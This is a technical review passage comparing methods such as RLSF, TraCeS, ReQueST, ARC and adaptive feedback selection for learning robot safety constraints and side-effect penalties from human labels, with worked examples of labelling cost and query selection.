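Low and colleagues compared the methods on eight tasks with a limit of 25 on the total true cost of a run. RLSF was given this limit, but TraCeS was not. The table gives averages over eight training runs, with the RLSF result first in each pair.

| Task | Labelled trajectories | True cost (limit 25) | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 3,244 / 5,830 | 1.6 / 16.2 | 41.9 / 43.2 |
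| PointCircle2 | 3,422 / 5,465 | 2.6 / 19.8 | 39.9 / 41.1 |
| CarCircle1 | 7,479 / 4,005 | 33.8 / 11.3 | 14.3 / 17.4 |
| CarCircle2 | 7,601 / 4,341 | 20.2 / 11.9 | 13.7 / 15.2 |
| Ant | 9,036 / 4,657 | 5.8 / 19.5 | 2,221 / 2,885 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,349 / 2,749 | 0.5 / 22.4 | 2,469 / 2,373 |
| Hopper | 6,690 / 2,993 | 20.4 / 17.1 | 1,578 / 1,611 |
| Walker2d | 15,227 / 5,735 | 0.3 / 24.1 | 2,798 / 2,211 |

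TraCeS used fewer labelled trajectories than RLSF on six tasks and earned more reward on six. RLSF used fewer on both PointCircle tasks and did much less harm on five tasks. On Walker2d, RLSF did almost no harm and earned more reward, but it used nearly three times as many labelled trajectories as TraCeS.

When Low and colleagues limited TraCeS to slightly fewer trajectories than RLSF on three tasks, TraCeS lost its advantage in reward. Its reward matched RLSF's on PointCircle2, but was 3% lower on PointCircle1 and 17% lower on Walker2d. TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 on all three tasks, but RLSF's costs were far lower.

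Average cost is an imperfect measure here because TraCeS is meant to make most runs acceptable, and many runs could exceed 25 even with an average of 24.1. The share of acceptable runs would have been a more direct test.

The trajectory counts in the table also leave out the labels in the existing dataset used to train both methods' initial estimators. Low and colleagues later tested TraCeS on four tasks without this initial training. Its average cost stayed below 25 on all four, though it generally earned less reward.

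More importantly, both methods in this comparison used trajectories with a checkpoint label every 20 steps, so a labelled run of 1,000 steps had 50 labels. A person could supply all 50 by identifying the first checkpoint by which a violation had occurred. But they would have to say roughly when the violation happened, which an accept-or-reject verdict doesn't require.

### How much the checkpoints matter

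Low and colleagues also tested TraCeS with only 1,000 labelled trajectories. The average cost stayed below 25 on all 12 tasks they tried, but the reward usually fell. At the assumed viewing speed, a person would need about 28 hours to watch 1,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps each. Low and colleagues then placed the checkpoints further apart without changing the number of trajectories.

| Task | Cost, every 20 steps | Cost, every 40 steps | Cost, every 100 steps |
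|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 21.3 | 28.3 | 22.6 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 24.5 | 26.3 |
| Walker2d | 22.6 | 29.6 | 28.0 |

Ant did slightly better with fewer checkpoints and earned more reward. Walker2d went over the limit and lost about 17% of its reward. Low and colleagues suggest that a good Walker2d policy runs close to the limit, so small mistakes about which steps to blame have a larger effect. Results were worse when verdicts came only at the end of each run, even with 5,000 trajectories. HalfCheetah's average cost was 50.8, twice the limit, and its reward was 1,530. With a fifth as many trajectories and a checkpoint every 20 steps, its cost had been 21.3 and its reward 2,086. Of the other three tasks, AntRun went slightly over the limit, at 26.6, while Ant and CarRun stayed below it.

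For HalfCheetah, then, knowing roughly when the violation happened was worth more than watching five times as many runs.

Label errors affected the tasks differently. Low and colleagues flipped a share of the labels at random, again with 1,000 trajectories. On CarRun, the cost fell from 21.4 to 11.7 when 10% of labels were wrong, because the agent became more cautious, but rose to 27.4 at 20%. On Hopper, the cost was already 33.9, over the limit, with 5% of labels wrong, and it reached 49.0 at 20%. Low and colleagues call the method robust to moderate noise, which seems too generous for Hopper. Human errors may also be harder to handle than random flips, since people are likely to miss the same kinds of brief violation repeatedly.

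The only test with a human annotator used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that can fall forwards or backwards. The robot received no task reward and only had to stay upright for 150 steps. For each of three training runs, the annotator labelled 100 trajectories, then judged ten new ones without knowing which method had produced them. The robot stayed upright in 20 of 30 trajectories (67%) with TraCeS and 15 of 30 (50%) with RLSF, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A fall is also easier to see than most side effects.

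### Harm that depends on history

Coarse labels can describe some kinds of harm that state labels cannot. Suppose a robot drives through a puddle and then over a rug. The rug gets wet, but it would have stayed dry if the robot had crossed it first. Penalties on single steps add up to the same total in either order, unless the state records whether the wheels are wet.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), most work assumes that people judge a run by adding up independent rewards for its steps. These rewards are called Markovian because each depends only on the current state and action. The survey also lists exceptions, including preference models with hidden states or memory.

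*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) studies side effects whose severity depends on the whole run. In one task, a car does mild harm if it drives fast through puddles for more than 25% of its route with no pedestrians nearby. In another, an agent pushes a box over a rug, and the harm is mild if it dirties up to 25% of the rug and severe if it dirties more. As with the carpet that slowly wears through, labels on single moves cannot capture these rules.

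A designer could add the missing history to the state, for instance by counting the puddles. Srivastava and colleagues object that a larger state can make planning intractable. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (Low, Kumar and Sanner, 2023) adds that changing the state may introduce new risks and require a lot of new data. A counter with five values multiplies the number of states by only five, which is often manageable, but the bigger difficulty is that the designer has to know what to count.

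Srivastava and colleagues instead learn the relevant history from labelled runs. Their model is a finite state controller, a small machine with a fixed number of nodes. After each step, it receives a few high-level facts, such as whether the car is in a puddle, whether it is driving fast and whether pedestrians are nearby. These facts determine the probability of moving to each of the other nodes. At the end of the run, the controller predicts no harm, mild harm or severe harm.

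The labels give the final category but not the nodes that the controller should have passed through. Srivastava and colleagues therefore use expectation-maximisation. This method estimates how likely each sequence of nodes is under the current controller, changes the controller to make the observed categories more likely, and then repeats both steps.

With 75 labelled runs of the box-pushing task, a controller with four nodes predicted the right category for 67% of new runs, and one with eight nodes for 91%. With 300 labelled runs of the driving task, which has longer runs and a more complicated rule, a controller with seven nodes reached 89%. RLSF and TraCeS needed far more labelled data, in the thousands of trajectories. But the tasks here take place on a 15 × 15 grid, and the designer chooses which high-level facts the controller tracks, so it could not learn about puddles if the designer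 had left them out.

To plan, the agent combines the controller with its model of the task, so that each combined state is an ordinary state paired with a controller node. This also enlarges the state space, by a factor of up to eight in the box-pushing task, but the agent learns from the labels what to remember. It then maximises task reward subject to limits on each category of harm and on the slack.

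The resulting agent avoided all harm in the driving task when it could give up 15% of its task performance. In box-pushing, it found no solution at 15% but avoided all harm at 20%. The earlier method of Saisubramanian and colleagues, which penalises single state-action pairs, still did severe harm in about 95% of box-pushing runs and 99% of driving runs, even with a perfect model of the side effects.

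This comparison is weaker evidence about the role of history than it seems, because the earlier method also failed when the harm did depend on single steps. It caused side effects in about 97% of box-pushing runs and every driving run. Srivastava and colleagues attribute these failures to the method's limit of (1 − γ)δ on the loss at each step. With γ at 0.99 and a slack of 5, that limit is 0.05, so the agent can never accept the loss of 5 from wrapping the box in a protective sheet. The new method lets the agent use all its slack at once. A fairer test of history would have given both methods the same rule for using slack.

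Low, Kumar and Sanner also learn from runs labelled by category. They train a supervised model to recognise harmful patterns over time, then combine it with the task model so the agent can improve its policy by gradient steps. Their method works in continuous tasks as well as on grids.

TraCeS can handle history too, because its recurrent network summarises the run so far and passes the summary to the policy. The policy needs this summary because a move that was acceptable early in the run may later exceed the annotator's tolerance. In the benchmark tasks, each harmful step adds 1 to the total cost and the limit is 25, so the first 25 harmful steps don't violate the constraint. The learned cost usually peaks around the step that takes the total over the limit, so a low learned cost on earlier steps isn't evidence that they did no harm.

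### Verdicts that point to a moment or a reason

In *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024), people choose between two trajectories and mark the steps that mattered most for their choice. In tests with a simulated annotator, these marks could speed up learning.

Marking the step where damage occurs would largely remove RLSF's bias. In the corridor example, the annotator rejected 60 runs because vases broke elsewhere. If they also mark the step at which each vase broke, the learner can count every earlier step as harmless and ignore every later one. Corridor steps are then never counted as harmful, and the corridor's p rises from 0.4 to 1. At the assumed times, watching 100 runs of 500 steps takes about 86 minutes, and 60 marks at 2 seconds each add 2 minutes.

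Late marks would be dangerous, though. At ten steps per second, an annotator who reacts half a second late places the mark five steps after the vase broke. The learner would then count breaking the vase as harmless, which is worse than the excess caution the mark was meant to correct. A safer rule is to treat the ten or twenty steps before the mark as a short rejected segment and only the steps before that as harmless.

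Annotators can also give a reason. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare two clips and label the reason for their choice, and a model learns to predict both the reward for each step and the reason. The paper points out that comparisons alone don't determine a unique reward for each step. If one run breaks a vase and dirties a rug while the other does neither, a preference for the second is consistent with a penalty for breaking the vase, for dirtying the rug or for both. The reason "it broke something" indicates that the penalty belongs to breaking the vase. Peng, Sun and colleagues similarly ask people which features made an example preferable, and derive a way to learn from the answers.

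Marking when harm happened and giving a reason for the verdict suit different kinds of harm. If a robot breaks a vase and drives onto a rug in the same move, a reason helps the learner work out which event was harmful, while a mark on that move helps little. Marks are better if the robot collides with something twice in a long run, because with only the reason "it hit something", the learner would have to find both collisions itself. If the robot dirties a rug slowly, a mark shows only when the annotator decided there was too much dirt. The reason "too much dirt on the rug" is more useful because it identifies what to track, provided that the learner can detect dirt.

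## Which states or trajectories should be sent to the annotator?

A robot in training makes far more runs than anyone can watch, so researchers have to choose which ones to label. Ideally they would choose the runs whose labels most improve the robot's final policy, but they usually can't compute which runs those are. Instead they use rules that are easier to compute, each of which misses some kinds of harm.

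### The value of an answer

The value of information is the improvement in its policy that a learner can expect from an answer:

VOI(q) = Σ P(a) · V(best policy after answer a) − V(best policy now)

Here, q is the question, the sum runs over the possible answers a, P(a) is the probability the learner gives to answer a, and V is a policy's expected score given what the learner knows at that point.

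Suppose the robot in the vase room can ask one question. Its direct route takes 8 moves and crosses a rug. The robot estimates a 20% chance that crossing the rug does severe harm, with a penalty of 10, and an 80% chance that it does none. A detour takes 14 moves and does no harm. A vase stands in a far corner, away from every sensible route. The robot estimates a 50% chance that breaking it would do severe rather than mild harm.

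Uncertainty sampling, a common rule, selects the question whose answer the learner can predict least well. Here that is the question about the vase, which has an expected information gain of 1 bit, compared with 0.72 bits for the question about the rug. But the robot will never go near the vase, so the answer would not improve its policy.

The answer about the rug could change the route. Without the answer, the robot crosses the rug, because crossing has an expected score of −8 − 0.2 × 10 = −10 and the other route scores −14. If the robot gets the answer first, it crosses only if the rug is safe, which raises the expected score to 0.8 × (−8) + 0.2 × (−14) = −9.2. The question is therefore worth 0.8 moves. If the possible penalty were 5 instead of 10, the question would be worth nothing, because the robot would cross even if it knew that crossing did harm.

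Entropy also doesn't depend on how bad the harm is. If the chance of harm is 1%, the annotator's answer carries 0.08 bits whether the penalty is 10 or 1,000. But the answer is worth 0.04 moves when the penalty is 10 and about 5.9 when it is 1,000. With the larger penalty, the robot takes the detour until someone confirms that the rug is safe.

This calculation is easy only because the room has two routes. In general, the learner has to refit the penalty function, plan again and evaluate the new policy for every possible answer to every candidate question. With 1,000 candidate runs, two answers each and ten minutes per refit, choosing one label would take two weeks. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) note in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* that the learner may also not know the environment where the agent will eventually work.

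### Asking about unfamiliar runs

Most methods for choosing what to label measure the learner's uncertainty. Chirra and colleagues point out that a neural network's probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and that training several networks to find where they disagree takes a lot of computing. Their method, RLSF, instead selects runs that contain unfamiliar states.

It multiplies the numbers that describe a state by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results. A matrix with ten rows gives a code of ten pluses and minuses, and similar states tend to share a code. RLSF counts how often each code occurs in the labelled runs. A state is novel if its code has a count of zero, and the annotator sees every run with at least e novel states, where e is a number the designer sets. (The paper's pseudocode prints this test the wrong way round.)

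Chirra and colleagues compared novelty sampling with four alternatives. Each alternative chose trajectories either at random or by the entropy of the predicted labels, and used either the same number of labels in every round or fewer as training went on. Novelty sampling used about 1,950 queries on average, and each alternative had 2,000. Entropy worked better than random choice, and the decreasing schedule worked better than the constant one, but novelty sampling beat all four alternatives. The averages cover only three training runs.

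A separate test supports the reasoning behind the rule: the network predicted labels less accurately on novel runs than on familiar ones.

Novelty sampling needs no schedule, because queries become rarer along with novel runs as the robot's behaviour settles down. But the designer can't tell beforehand how much labelling the project will need. In a driving scenario with a blocked road, RLSF showed the annotator 6,242 runs on average, give or take 778. A team that could label only 3,000 would have to raise e or stop early.

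A run can also be novel for reasons unrelated to harm. If the robot's state includes camera images, repainting the room may make many harmless runs count as novel.

The opposite mistake, giving the same code to states that differ in important ways, is more worrying. Doubling every number in a state leaves the signs unchanged, so both versions get the same code. If the state recorded only the robot's velocity, a robot moving at 2 metres per second would count as familiar once the annotator had seen it move at 1 metre per second in the same direction, even if only the faster robot breaks things. Chirra and colleagues' states contain much more than velocity, so an exact match is unlikely, but the example shows why the code should preserve whatever makes an action harmful.

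### Asking where the predicted cost is least certain

TraCeS, the method of Low and colleagues, predicts a range of possible costs for each step instead of a single number. It ranks runs by their coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the total predicted cost divided by its mean:

CV = √(sum of the steps' variances) / (sum of the steps' mean costs)

The runs with the highest values go to the annotator. TraCeS gets this score from the network it already has, without training an ensemble.

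Selecting runs by coefficient of variation doesn't always find the one whose verdict is hardest to predict. In TraCeS, a run with total cost c has a probability of e^(−c) of being acceptable, which gives these approximate figures for three hypothetical runs.

| Mean cost | Standard deviation | CV | Chance of acceptance | Bits in the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.45 |
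| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2% | 0.13 |

TraCeS would choose the run with a 90% chance of acceptance, although a verdict on the run with a 50% chance would provide more than twice as much information.

The score is also higher for runs where one step accounts for most of the predicted cost. If 100 steps contribute equally and independently, their errors partly cancel, and the coefficient of variation is a tenth of what it would be for a single such step. This bias may help find sudden harm, such as a collision, but it lowers the ranking of gradual harm, such as a carpet wearing through.

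Low and colleagues compared the rule with random selection on 12 tasks, with 1,000 labelled trajectories each. The limit on the true cost was 25. The results were mixed, as these four tasks show.

| Task | Cost, random | Cost, CV | Reward, random | Reward, CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 31.1 | 18.0 | 1,293 | 1,426 |
| BallRun | 30.8 | 24.3 | 402 | 414 |
| Walker2d | 18.9 | 22.6 | 1,361 | 1,657 |
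| PointCircle2 | 17.0 | 22.1 | 40.8 | 39.5 |

With random selection, the average cost exceeded the limit only on Hopper and BallRun, and it was lower than with selection by coefficient of variation on five of the 12 tasks. Selection by coefficient of variation kept the average cost within the limit on every task and earned more reward on ten, though often only slightly more. Low and colleagues suggest that the selection method mattered on Hopper and BallRun because early runs there can contain large, concentrated violations. On most of the other tasks, a random sample of a thousand seems to have been informative enough.

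### Labelling behaviour that never happened

Ranking by novelty or dispersion only works on runs the robot has already made. If a robot has never driven down the stairs, no ranking of its runs will get that behavior labeled, and collecting an example could destroy the robot.

Reddy and colleagues avoid this with ReQueST, which invents the behaviour that people label. It first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, using recordings of random behaviour. It then searches for an imaginary trajectory τ that maximises

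J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

ReQueST searches for trajectories to label using an acquisition function J, which measures how useful a label on the trajectory would be, and the trajectory's likelihood p(τ), which comes from a model of the environment. It uses four acquisition functions, each of which produces its own trajectories. A person marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe, several neural networks learn from the labels, and the search starts again.

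| What J maximises | Example in the vase room | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between networks | Driving along the edge of the rug | Settle cases where the networks differ |
| Predicted reward | Taking a shortcut that looks excellent | Expose harm that the networks have missed |
| Negative predicted reward | Driving into every vase | Add examples of unsafe states |
| Distance from labelled trajectories | Circling in an unused corner | Cover more kinds of behaviour |

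Disagreement between networks can distinguish two situations that uncertainty sampling treats as the same. Suppose one network predicts a 90% chance that a move is unsafe and another predicts 10%. The average is 50%, so the entropy of the predicted answer is 1 bit. Reddy and colleagues measure disagreement by how far each network's prediction lies from the average, here 0.53 bits. If both networks predict 50%, the entropy is still 1 bit but the disagreement is zero. Both may have learned that annotators label this move inconsistently, in which case another label would teach them little.

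The constant λ controls how realistic the imaginary behaviour has to be. When λ is zero, the search may produce trajectories that people can't make sense of, such as a vase passing through a wall. When λ is very high, the search produces only ordinary behaviour and leaves out the unusual cases that people most need to judge. DeepMind's blog post *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) reports that the best value of λ and the usefulness of each acquisition function varied between tasks.

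In one task, an agent has to reach a goal and avoid a trap in the upper right corner of a square. During training it starts in the lower left corner, finds the goal and has no reason to explore further, so methods that label its actual runs never learn about the trap. In the test, the agent starts in the upper right corner. Agents trained with those methods failed 75% of the time, while the ReQueST agent never entered the trap. All the labels came from simulated users.

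In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with human contractors and a more realistic setting. The agent sees a 3D arena in first person and has to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

Contractors first explored the arena by hand, trying not to fall. Rahtz and colleagues trained the model of the environment on these recordings, then used the model to generate short imaginary clips. A contractor drew a curve over each clip to show how good or bad every moment was, with negative values near the edge. Contractors drew 500 curves on random behaviour in the first round and 200 in the second, half on clips with the highest predicted reward and half on those with the lowest.

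| Work | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring the arena | 15,000 trajectories | 160 hours |
| Drawing curves, first round | 500 clips | 8 hours |
| Drawing curves, second round | 200 clips | 2 hours |

Labelling took only 6% of the human time. The other 94% went into recordings used to train the model to simulate the arena, so a count of labels would have missed most of the human effort. ReQueST therefore takes less human time per project if recordings already exist or if several projects can share one model.

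Each clip had 50 steps, less than a second of play. Rahtz and colleagues report about 90 seconds per curve, but 700 curves in ten hours is 51 seconds each. At either rate, the contractors spent far longer on each moment than the annotators in Cabi and colleagues' study, who could label hundreds of frames per minute.

In the arena without walls, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning. Nearly all of the remaining falls happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring. The agent collected two of the three apples on average. When Rahtz and colleagues left every recording that contained a fall out of training, the resulting agent was about as safe.

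That last result may not carry over to a robot that could break a vase. A contractor can tell from a clip that the agent is heading for the edge, and can give the approach a negative score without seeing a fall. But if nobody has recorded a vase breaking, the model has no example of what happens when a robot hits one. It might generate a clip of the robot pushing the vase gently aside, which the annotator would then approve.

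### Letting the annotator split the run

In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, Cui and Niekum choose one trajectory to show a person and ask for a more informative answer. Their method, ARC, has the person mark where the trajectory changes from good to bad or back again. In random grid worlds, a trajectory of eight moves needed two marks on average, and those marks labelled all eight moves.

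To choose a trajectory, ARC keeps a large sample of reward functions that fit the labels so far. It computes the best policy for some of them and uses those policies to generate candidate trajectories. For each move in a candidate, it estimates how much the answers "good" and "bad" would each change the sample, and weights each change by the probability of that answer. It then adds up the results for each candidate, counting later moves for less because their estimates depend on guesses about the earlier ones, and sends the annotator the candidate with the largest total.

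Cui and Niekum decided against building trajectories by picking the most informative action at every step. Such a trajectory might move back and forth between two squares, which people would find hard to judge, whereas one from a single policy at least has a recognisable purpose.

The experiments compared ARC with random trajectory selection and with an older method in which the annotator gives the best action in the most uncertain states. On 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, ARC learned much faster than random selection. It started behind the older method and slowly caught up when each round covered eight moves, but it did better for the same labelling effort.

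Their measure of effort counts one mark, one label and one demonstrated action as equal. The annotator was a program. With the times assumed earlier, a person would take about 6.7 seconds to annotate an eight-move run with two marks (2.7 to watch and 4 to mark). Labeling eight separate states would take 16 seconds, or 40 if every state comes from an unfamiliar scene. ARC therefore seems likely to keep its advantage when effort is measured in seconds, provided that people can place the marks accurately.

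The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle. ARC draws two new samples of reward functions for every move in every candidate, and each step of the sampling solves a planning problem. With ten candidates of eight moves and 12,000 steps per sample, choosing one query would mean solving nearly 2 million planning problems, which is feasible on a small grid but impractical for most robots.

ARC would also need a different question to teach a side-effect penalty. Its annotator marks a move as bad if a better one exists, so a slow but harmless detour counts as bad. Asking only about harm would avoid this, but would require changing ARC's formula for interpreting the answers.

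The information gained from an answer can differ from how much the answer improves the learned policy. In a small example on a 5 × 5 grid, Cui and Niekum asked about one action at a time and tracked both the uncertainty about the reward and the loss from following the learned policy. The second answer reduced the uncertainty from 232 to 160 but the loss only from 32% to 28%. The fourth reduced the uncertainty only from 152 to 150 but the loss from 24% to zero.

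### Choosing labels for their effect on the policy

Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, judge a set of labels only by the policy it produces. Their agent has a fixed collection of recorded moves without rewards. It can see the true rewards in a limited number of states, treats every other reward as zero, and learns a policy from the recordings.

Even on a small problem, nobody can try every set of labels. There are about 10¹⁴ ways to choose 25 states out of 50, and testing them at 2,000 per minute would take about 120,000 years. Chaudhari and colleagues estimate about a million years, which seems too high. They instead tested simple rules for choosing states on several tasks. The table shows the average score after labelling 30% of the states, where higher is better.

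| Task | States common in the recordings | States the current policy visits | States at random | Best possible set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 5.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Tree | 11.8 | 12.6 | 10.3 | 17.7 |
| CliffWalk | −463 | −93 | −1,275 | −84 |
| TwoRooms | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

No selection rule was best in every environment. In TwoRooms, the agent has to pass through a doorway that rarely appears in the recordings, so choosing states at random was more likely to include it. In CliffWalk, labelling the states that the current policy visits worked far better than either alternative. This is likely because an unlabelled cliff has a reward of zero, so the policy moves towards it, receives a label that shows the penalty, and then changes.

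Chaudhari and colleagues also tried a mixed rule that begins with common states and gradually moves towards states that lead to the most valuable state found so far. It generally did well with larger budgets, when the agent's estimates of value had become more reliable.

The best sets included states along high-scoring routes and, where actions had unpredictable results, nearby states that helped the agent recover. They also included traps and other penalty states, even when the budget was small.

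The usefulness of a label depends on what the agent assumes about unlabelled states. Chaudhari's agent treats them as harmless and doesn't apply a label to similar states. A "harmless" label therefore never changes its policy, and only labels on harmful states it would otherwise enter are useful. Zhang's robot forbids every change until it has permission, so it learns only from the answer "allowed". Designers should therefore ask annotators about possible hidden harms if the robot is permissive, and about possibly needless restrictions if it is cautious.

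The agent can choose states better if it is allowed to test policies beforehand. A greedy method that adds one state at a time, picking the one whose label improves the policy most, came close to the best possible set. But each test requires a policy's true score, and choosing 25 states out of 50 takes 950 tests. If a person spent a minute judging each policy for harm, choosing the states would take nearly 16 hours, while labeling them would take less than a minute. This much testing is worthwhile only if the project can reuse the chosen states many times. Chaudhari and colleagues found that a good set still worked when the recordings came from a different policy in the same environment.

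Active constraint learning reduces the number of questions in another way. In *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (2022), Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues study how a learner can find the best allowed option when it is given the value of each option but not told which are allowed. It can ignore any option that couldn't be the best allowed one.

Suppose the robot knows that a 14-move route is allowed but isn't sure about routes of 8, 11 and 20 moves. It never needs to ask about the 20-move route, however uncertain it is, because it already has a shorter one. It can ask about the 8-move route first and stop if the answer is yes. Lindner and colleagues assume that the constraint is a weighted sum of known features, so an answer about one route also helps predict the others. The assumption fails if the harm depends on something missing from the features.

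### Harm that the learner is sure doesn't exist

All the rules based on uncertainty can miss a harm when the learner's predictions are confident but wrong. After thousands of approvals, a network might put the chance that driving into a glass table is harmful at 0.1%, because no labelled run contains one. The expected information from a label would then be 0.01 bits, compared with 0.97 bits for a rug with a 40% chance of harm, so the rug would always come first. Using the exact value of information doesn't solve the problem, because the learner would calculate it from the same wrong probabilities.

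ReQueST's search for high predicted reward is a better defence. If the network predicts no harm from going through the glass table and the shortest route does so, that route will have a high predicted reward and the annotator will see it. A project can do the same without ReQueST by regularly showing people the robot's current planned route. This finds the mistakes that are about to affect the robot's behaviour, but not those that would matter only in another room.

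Randomly selected runs can reveal harms that the network overlooks, but finding rare ones is slow. If one run in 1,000 contains such a harm, a random sample needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of including one. At the assumed 11.9 seconds per 100-step run, labeling that sample takes about ten hours. Spending a small share of the budget on random runs will therefore catch fairly common mistakes but not very rare ones.

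Active selection can also distort what the learner infers from the labels. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 runs through a harmless corridor and breaks a vase elsewhere in 300 of them. If annotators labelled every run, they would accept 70%, and RLSF would correctly treat the corridor as safe. But if a selection rule picks 100 doubtful runs and annotators reject 60, the corridor appears in 40 accepted runs and 60 rejected ones. RLSF then marks it unsafe, even though the annotators made no mistakes and the robot behaved the same way in both cases.

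The learner can correct for this if every run had a known chance of selection, by weighting each run by the inverse of that chance. A run with a 1 in 20 chance then counts twenty times. The correction is impossible if the rule always takes the top of a ranking, because the other runs had no chance of selection. Labelling some randomly chosen runs also helps, since it shows how often the robot does harm. But a skewed sample can be useful. Reddy and colleagues deliberately add bad behaviour because the networks would otherwise see too few unsafe states to learn from.

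Asking for many labels at once can also waste most of them. The 20 most uncertain runs in a batch may all pass the same vase, and the first label then makes the other 19 nearly redundant. Choosing critical states from different clusters, as *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* does, avoids many of these duplicates.

However, states from different scenes take longer to label than states from the same scene. A selection rule that ranks states by information alone does not account for this difference. Dividing each state's score by its expected labelling time would correct for it, and would sometimes favour a second question about a scene the annotator already understands.

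## Can the learner choose both where to ask and what kind of answer to request?

The selection rules above determine which behaviour a person labels but keep the form of the answer fixed, even though the best form can vary from place to place. Suppose the robot stands among vases and exactly one of its four moves is safe, with each equally likely to be the safe one. A yes-or-no answer about one move gives h(0.25) = 0.81 bits, while a demonstration of the safe move gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the yes-or-no answer takes 2 seconds, the demonstration gives more information per second as long as it takes less than 4.9 seconds. On open floor, where the robot is already nearly certain that every move is harmless, a demonstration takes longer than a yes-or-no answer and adds almost no information.

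*Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* presents adaptive feedback selection (AFS), a method that chooses both the states to ask about and the format of the feedback. The formats are the approvals, corrections, demonstrations and choices between two actions described earlier, plus approvals and corrections in which the person grades the harm.

### One round of questions

AFS first groups states with similar features, using a standard clustering algorithm. In the vase room it makes three groups: squares without a vase, vases on carpet and vases on the hard floor.

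It then gives each group a weight that depends on how wrong the robot's recent predictions there were. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(l) · log (p(l) / q(l))

The sum runs over the three categories l (no harm, mild harm and severe harm). For a given state, p(l) is the share of the robot's moves that the feedback puts in category l, and q(l) is the share that the robot predicted. The divergence is zero when p and q match. AFS uses the predictions from before the latest feedback, because a model retrained on that feedback may fit the new labels, which would hide the mistake.

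The weights determine how many states AFS samples from each group. Suppose it samples ten states and the weights are 65%, 28% and 7%. It rounds down to 6, 2 and 0, raises the 0 to 1 so that no group goes unchecked, and takes the tenth state from the group with the highest weight. The robot then asks about 7, 2 and 1 states, chosen at random within each group. The minimum of one gives some protection when the robot confidently predicts that harmful states are safe, provided those states form a group of their own.

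AFS next chooses one format and uses it for all ten states. It adds the answers to its data, retrains a random forest to predict the harm from each move, and begins another round. It stops when the budget runs out or when the new predictions match the feedback closely enough in every state.

The paper motivates AFS with the example of a person who will give detailed corrections near a fragile vase but only quick approvals during routine movement. A single round can't accommodate these preferences, because it uses one format for states from every group. To do so, the robot would have to choose a format for each group separately.

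### When the prediction contains a zero

In the paper's worked example, the robot predicts that all four moves in a state are harmless, so q = (1, 0, 0). A person then rejects one move. A plain rejection doesn't show how bad the harm is, so AFS records it as severe. The other three moves count as harmless, which gives p = (0.75, 0, 0.25). The last term of the divergence is 0.25 · log(0.25 / 0), which is infinite.

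The robot can't use an infinite weight to decide how many states to sample, and the article gives no rule for avoiding one. The usual remedy is smoothing, which gives every category a small minimum predicted probability, but the size of that minimum affects where the robot asks next.

In a state from another group, the robot predicted one severe move out of four, but the feedback puts three in that category. That prediction is wrong about at least two moves, while the prediction for the state above is wrong about only one. The table gives the divergences in bits and the share of the weight the first group would get if these were the only two groups.

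| Minimum probability | First state | Second state | Weight of first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 53% |
| 0.001 | 1.68 | 0.79 | 68% |
| 0.0001 | 2.51 | 0.79 | 76% |

A smaller minimum sends more questions to the group where harm came as a complete surprise. A designer may want this, but should choose it deliberately.

The divergence also does not depend on which move causes the harm. Suppose that moving forward breaks a vase, but the robot predicts that moving left does. Both the feedback and the prediction come to (0.75, 0, 0.25), so the divergence is zero and AFS scores a dangerous mistake as a perfect prediction. An earlier version of the method, in *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), sums over actions instead of categories, so it should detect the error.

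### Choosing a format

AFS asks for the format f with the highest score:

score(f) = ψ(f) / (V_f · C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε))

ψ(f) is the probability that the person answers a request in format f, C(f) is the effort answering takes, t is the current round number, n_f is how many times the person has answered in that format, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. V_f is the average divergence between the feedback and the robot's predictions after it retrains on that feedback. If the person doesn't answer, V_f stays the same.

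The formula divides by V_f in all the versions, and Anand and Saisubramanian explain that a lower V_f marks a more helpful format. If the robot's predictions still disagree with the answers after retraining, it has learned little from those answers. The division therefore seems intentional rather than a misprint, even though the 2026 article calls V_f the information gain.

The second term raises the score of formats the robot has seldom used. It shrinks as the robot collects answers in a format and grows slowly while the robot uses other formats. Methods for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts use a similar bonus. The hypothetical scores below are for round 25 and use natural logarithms.

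| Format | ψ | C | V | Answers so far | First term | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 12 | 1.50 | 0.52 | 2.02 |
| Correction | 0.6 | 2 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 2.30 |
| Demonstration | 0.5 | 3 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.83 | 1.27 | 2.10 |

The robot asks for corrections. Without the bonus, approvals would tie with corrections, and demonstrations would be far behind.

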